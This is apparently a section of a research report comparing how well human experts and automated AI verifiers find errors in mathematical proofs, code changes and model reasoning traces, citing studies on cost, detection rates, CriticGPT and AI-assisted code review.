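Expert checking is slow even when the proofs are short enough to read in a few minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs, a combined average of about 45 minutes per proof. The clinicians who evaluated GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 judges must have worked faster, because they finished in four weeks and would have had only about 22 minutes per proof even if they had all worked full time.

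Automated verifiers cost far less than human experts. In Grayzel's test, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 16 cents per proof and GPT-OSS-120B less than a fifth of a cent. An expert paid $40 an hour would cost $30 for 45 minutes of checking, nearly 200 times as much as Opus.

The cheapest models may not be good enough to judge proofs without a reference solution, which most people reading a reasoning trace also lack. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports trying and rejecting GPT-OSS-120B and other inexpensive judges because they were too inaccurate or favoured proofs by certain models. Grayzel also cites *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), in which cheap judges without references were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

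### Finished solutions and raw traces

The CELS arguments are short, and Ospanov and colleagues started from official olympiad solutions. Gonzalez and colleagues allowed each model up to 16,384 tokens, so some of their proofs may have run to several thousand tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, but their judges read the finished proof, not the reasoning that led to it. Recchia and colleagues list long reasoning traces as a subject for future work.

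A test on raw traces would need a rule for abandoned attempts. Luong and colleagues instruct their automated grader to give full marks if the submission ends in a complete and correct proof, whatever mistakes came earlier. Under that rule, a checker would have to work out which parts of a trace belong to the final argument. People find that hard, and software has also done poorly on long traces, so there is no good basis for predicting whether people or software would do better.

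### Checking with software's help

People and software together might do better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's criticisms. They also cite a study by Bowman and others in which people who could question a model gave more accurate answers than either people or the model alone. Neither study involved checking long mathematical arguments.

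The closest evidence from mathematics comes from Dekoninck and colleagues. After their judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving the judges summaries by o4-mini that listed possible gaps and mistakes but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at detecting errors.

The researchers worried that the summaries might bias the judges. They compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after introducing the summaries, found no significant difference, and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges. But agreement should also have risen if the summaries had helped judges catch errors they would otherwise have missed, so the lack of a clear change suggests that any improvement in accuracy was small. With only a few hundred proofs from before the summaries were introduced, a shift of three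 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

No known controlled experiment has tested whether flags help people find more errors in mathematical proofs, or whether people accept incorrect flags and stop looking elsewhere. The fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because participants rejected only 40% of wrong answers when a model's explanation supported the answer.

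A general warning may change people's verdicts even if it doesn't point to a particular step. Partway through the medical project, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician, who had reviewed every question, then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The others, who had split the same questions among themselves, showed no significant change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not have caused the first clinician's improvement.

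People can also divide the work with software by reading only some of the proofs. Under Grayzel's strictest rule, the three cheap models would accept about 310 of the 1,000 proofs, and about 45 of those would be flawed according to the human grades. An expert who read only the accepted proofs and caught 90% of the flawed ones would miss four or five, while reading less than a third of all the proofs. But about 76 good proofs would stay rejected. Reading the rejected proofs instead would recover most of those but leave all 45 flawed proofs accepted. The estimate of four or five assumes that the expert is no worse than usual at finding errors the software missed, which may be the hardest to find.

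## People and automated verifiers compared on code

In controlled experiments, a programmer reading a short program or code change finds about half of the planted problems. Review software has improved quickly, and the best system in a large 2026 test found 72% of known bugs in changes to real projects. These figures come from different code, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far ahead software is. Almost all of this research is about finished code, not the reasoning a model wrote before producing it.

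### Testing a suspicion by running the program

A programmer who doubts a line of code can often resolve the doubt by running it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a Python function that should return n separate empty lists. The faulty version, `[[]] * n`, makes one list and refers to it n times. The output looks right when printed, but a programmer who adds an item to the first list will see it appear in all the others, and can spot the problem this way without knowing the rule behind it.

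The reader still has to think of that test and know what the program should do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five familiar planted bugs in every run. The next set of bugs broke conventions that the code did not state. One, for example, divided an annual insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the industry's rule uses actual days. AI reviewers caught these bugs at rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Running a program with a bug like this produces a plausible number and no sign that it is wrong.

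Faulty tests can also make the correctness labels wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study of language models as code reviewers and found that its checking program had never run the tests for one collection of problems. Even after an audit of the labels, counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed. Models asked to explain and fix the code seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% with corrected labels.

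Running a program does not check the reasoning behind it. A model might write that `[[]] * n` makes separate lists, but then build them one at a time because that is easier to read. The program passes every test, and the false claim stays in the trace. A program can also fail its tests when the model planned it correctly but typed the wrong variable name. The experiments and company records below all concern finished code, as does Python650, the set of programs in FindTheFlaws.

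### What one reviewer finds

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Every version contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and one of two security flaws. Eighty reviewers received a version with SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one.

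After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code had a security flaw, and those who had missed it could look again.

| Planted defect | Found in the first review | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | 76 of 146 (52%) |

Both security flaws come from failing to check input, but reviewers were three times as likely to find the one with a familiar pattern. Two thirds of the reviewers whose code had the unchecked number missed it even after the warning, and some mistook the ordinary bug for the flaw the researchers meant.

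People who reviewed code more often did better at finding the security flaws. Years of professional experience and time spent on the review made no significant difference. Reviewers who found the ordinary bug were also not significantly more likely to find the security flaws. The researchers excluded people who made no remarks or admitted not taking the task seriously, so careless reviewers in real projects may do worse.

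Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Professional developers working unaided found a median of 50% of the planted problems per review. Only about 14 of the 48 affected what a program did, and the rest were things like duplicated code or misleading comments. Reviewers also noticed different things. When three people reviewed the same program, eight of the issues they raised were in places where only one of them had commented.

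Results are similar for spreadsheets, where people check formulas instead of program code. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites two experiments in which individuals found 51% and 66% of planted errors.

Some older figures are much higher. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s found 82% of a product's defects. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8, so the 82% appears to be inspection's share of the defects found by either method (38 of 46 is about 83%). Its share of all defects would be lower if both methods missed some. The paper also reports that when Adam Porter and colleagues compared ways of organizing inspections, the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and the process made little difference.

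### Reading speed and the amount of code

Inspectors who read faster find fewer errors per line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports the figures in the first two columns below, which come from research by Basili and Perricone. The last column is the product of the first two, assuming one error per faulty line.

| Lines read per hour | Share of lines in which inspectors found an error | Errors found per hour |
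|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |

Someone who must find as many errors as possible in one piece of code should read slowly. Someone with more code than they have time to read slowly may find more errors in total at the middle speed. But these figures do not prove that speed causes misses, because inspectors may slow down when the code has more errors to find.

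In one set of industrial records, inspectors found 72% more errors when the pieces of code were shorter, but *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* notes that experiments had not varied length systematically.

People often read far faster than any speed in the table. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best rate at about one page an hour. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors using checklists that directed them to particular parts of the code covered about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments.

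### CriticGPT, people, and the two together

Few studies since OpenAI's 2024 experiment have compared people, software and the two together so directly, though the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors also checked that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

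Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then wrote critiques of the code. They could run it and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, wrote its critiques without doing either. Raters who did not know who had written each critique judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug and whether it contained invented problems or trivial complaints.

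CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper gives the exact shares only in a chart. A critic model had sometimes missed these bugs, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The software's advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which a person had already caught once. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to those of unaided people 60% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to their shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

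The models also reported many more nonexistent problems than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added any, so they contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

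score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized.

Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that missed fewer real problems but included more invented ones. For a given rate of invented problems, people using CriticGPT covered the serious issues more fully than the model alone did at any setting.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. A later OpenAI post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, treats it as a question of cost. If P is the chance that a comment is right, it is worth showing when

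P × saving from a real bug > cost of checking + (1 − P) × harm from a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take two hours to deal with later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes five more. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. A comment that would save only two minutes, such as one about a typo, is not worth showing even if it is certainly right.

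In another of the 2024 tests, contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working solution from a pair of answers to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic could not find these bugs, because they had generated many solutions to get a correct one but only one critique of each solution.

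### When people start from an automated review

Tufano and colleagues also had developers start with a review written by GPT-4. These reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, but the developers found a median of 50%, the same as without help. If they had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, as unaided reviewers would have, they would have reached about 71%.

The automated reviews seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code. Developers commented on 484 different lines in 24 unaided reviews and on 371 in 24 reviews with GPT-4's help. The experiment was small, though, and its statistical model is consistent with GPT-4's help having halved or doubled the odds of finding a given problem.

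In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that correctly listed every planted problem, and told them that software had written it. Developers kept almost all of its comments but saved no time, since they still had to check each one against the code. The review contained no false comments, so this condition could not test whether developers would have rejected them. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the automated comments only after they have finished their own review.

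### Known bugs in real projects

The largest recent comparison, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. Each of the 1,000 contained a real bug that people later fixed. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and somebody reported it after the merge in the rest.

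Review agents (language models that can search the project and run commands) then examined each change without being told it had a bug. In the table, a bug counts as found if it appeared among an agent's five most important comments.

| Bugs | Original human reviewers | Claude Opus 5 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in review | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Missed in review | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| All | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

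The figures in the human column result entirely from how the researchers chose the bugs. If reviewers in these projects catch three bugs for every one they miss, their true detection rate is 75%, but a collection with equal numbers of caught and missed bugs would still put it at 50%. The researchers did find similar numbers of both kinds while building the collection, but only after heavy sampling and filtering, and no such count can include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

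Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past the original reviewers, so software can add to human review. The model also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. The test does not give a false-alarm rate, because the scoring checked only whether one of the agent's comments, about six per change, matched the known bug.

Agents improved quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, found 47.7% of the same bugs. Agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. They also did worse in two large private projects at one company, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. Human reviewers were comparatively better at finding problems that would make code hard to maintain, while agents were comparatively better at finding severe bugs.

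The agents seldom checked code by running it. Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its turns and spent most turns reading and searching. Some failures occurred because an agent relied on a misleading comment or description of the change. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. That result comes from the company that sells the reviewer and includes no comparison with human reviewers.

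Accuracy is harder to compare in studies where the defects are not known in advance. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' suggestions, but about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful, so the human comments were not a complete list of the issues. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a lower rate than for human suggestions. Adoption also depends on taste and trust, so it does not measure accuracy.

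### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered staff to double output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not rise.

Over the same period, the workload per human reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

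The stable revert rate does not show that reviewers kept finding the errors, because a revert, like a printed correction to a proof, happens only if somebody notices the error and acts on it. If 4% of merged changes contain an error, people notice half of those, and the team reverts half of the ones they notice, the revert rate is 1%. If errors double to 8%, people notice only a quarter, and the team still reverts half of those, the rate is still 1%.

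Teams may also fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. Even if quality did hold up, the reason could be automated tests, the review software or better code from developers. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

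Reviewers also commented less in public projects from 224 organizations, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code or less careful reading, and the counts alone don't show which.

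### Long traces about code

No known study has measured how often people locate known errors in a model's long reasoning about code. The closest is *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), in which 21 people assessed traces by six models on 100 programming tasks. It used the participants' own annotations to identify problematic traces, so it does not show how many errors they missed. DeltaBench includes programming traces with labelled errors, but it has no scores for individual annotators.

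In the 2024 project, OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on each code answer, including the time to write a critique. The answers averaged between 313 and 396 tokens, depending on the set. Reviewing a trace of 4,418 tokens at that pace would take between nine and twelve hours.

A reader could save much of that time by testing claims instead of rereading them. To check a claim that a total is 12 after the third pass through a loop, the reader can add one line of code that prints the total. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* used this kind of test to find where models' predictions about a program first differed from what it did. Long traces about code may therefore be easier to check than equally long proofs, at least where the traces describe what a program does.

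Other claims in a trace have no such test, including claims about what the user wanted or which inputs the program will receive. The unchecked number in the experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that people will struggle to check these claims. If a trace leaves out negative numbers, every sentence in it may still be true, and the program will pass every test written by someone who also overlooked them.
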